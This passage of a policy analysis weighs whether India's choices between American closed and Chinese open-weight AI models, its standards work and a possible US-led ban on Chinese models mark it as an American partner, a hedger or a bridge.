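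Krishnan warned in October that companies can learn from the data Indians give their proprietary models. The government is therefore turning towards open-weight models, which departments can run in India without sending data abroad. Most of the best closed models are American, while Chinese companies make most of the leading open ones. Unless Indian models from Sarvam or BharatGen are good enough, this change could move departments from American models to Chinese ones.

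The government has already shown that it will consider Chinese models. In January 2025 Vaishnaw said that India would host the Chinese model DeepSeek on Indian servers. At about the same time, the finance ministry told its staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices. Officials treated the two countries' products alike and worried mainly about where the data went, as they would if India were hedging between the two.

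Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told the December conference that governments should weigh the cost of switching suppliers. That cost is a good measure of India's autonomy. Suppose the pensions department runs its helpline on an American model and loses access. Its engineers might restore the service in a month if they have kept their own test questions and records and already tried an open model, but it could take a year if they built everything around one company's software. Officials could measure the delay now by making each department practise a switch.

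**Standards** are weaker evidence of India's loyalties, because a country can adopt a good standard without taking sides. India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which comes from an international body in which both Americans and Chinese take part. The American government's AI standards centre is also working on standards for AI agents, according to Brookings. MeitY wants a way to stop agents that go out of control, so it may well borrow from that work.

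The view that India acts as a bridge would have stronger support if Indian delegates raised other countries' problems at the standards bodies. For example, they might use results that Kenyan researchers had collected to argue for safety tests in Kiswahili.

### A choice about Chinese models

The clearest test of India's position would come if American officials asked Pax Silica's members to keep Chinese open-weight models out of government systems. The request is plausible because the State Department wants the coalition to build trusted technology, including foundation models, and the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration are planning a joint list of technologies to protect. MeitY could apply such a ban through the planned panel of approved AI companies for government projects.

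As a partner in the American camp, India would refuse to admit products built on Chinese models, even if they ran on Indian servers and passed every safety test. As a hedger, it would admit them on the same conditions as American ones, such as local hosting and an independent check for hidden behaviour, and might use them to negotiate a better price from American suppliers. As a bridge, it would also publish the test results and methods, so that a ministry in Dhaka or Nairobi could choose for itself between American and Chinese models.

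A ban on Chinese models would not by itself show which camp India was in, since India blocked TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 for its own security reasons, long before Pax Silica existed. MeitY's reasons and timing would matter more. A ban would be weak evidence of alignment if MeitY had found a flaw in the models and held American models to the same test. The case for seeing India as a partner would be much stronger if MeitY barred Chinese models without testing them, a few weeks after the coalition published its list.
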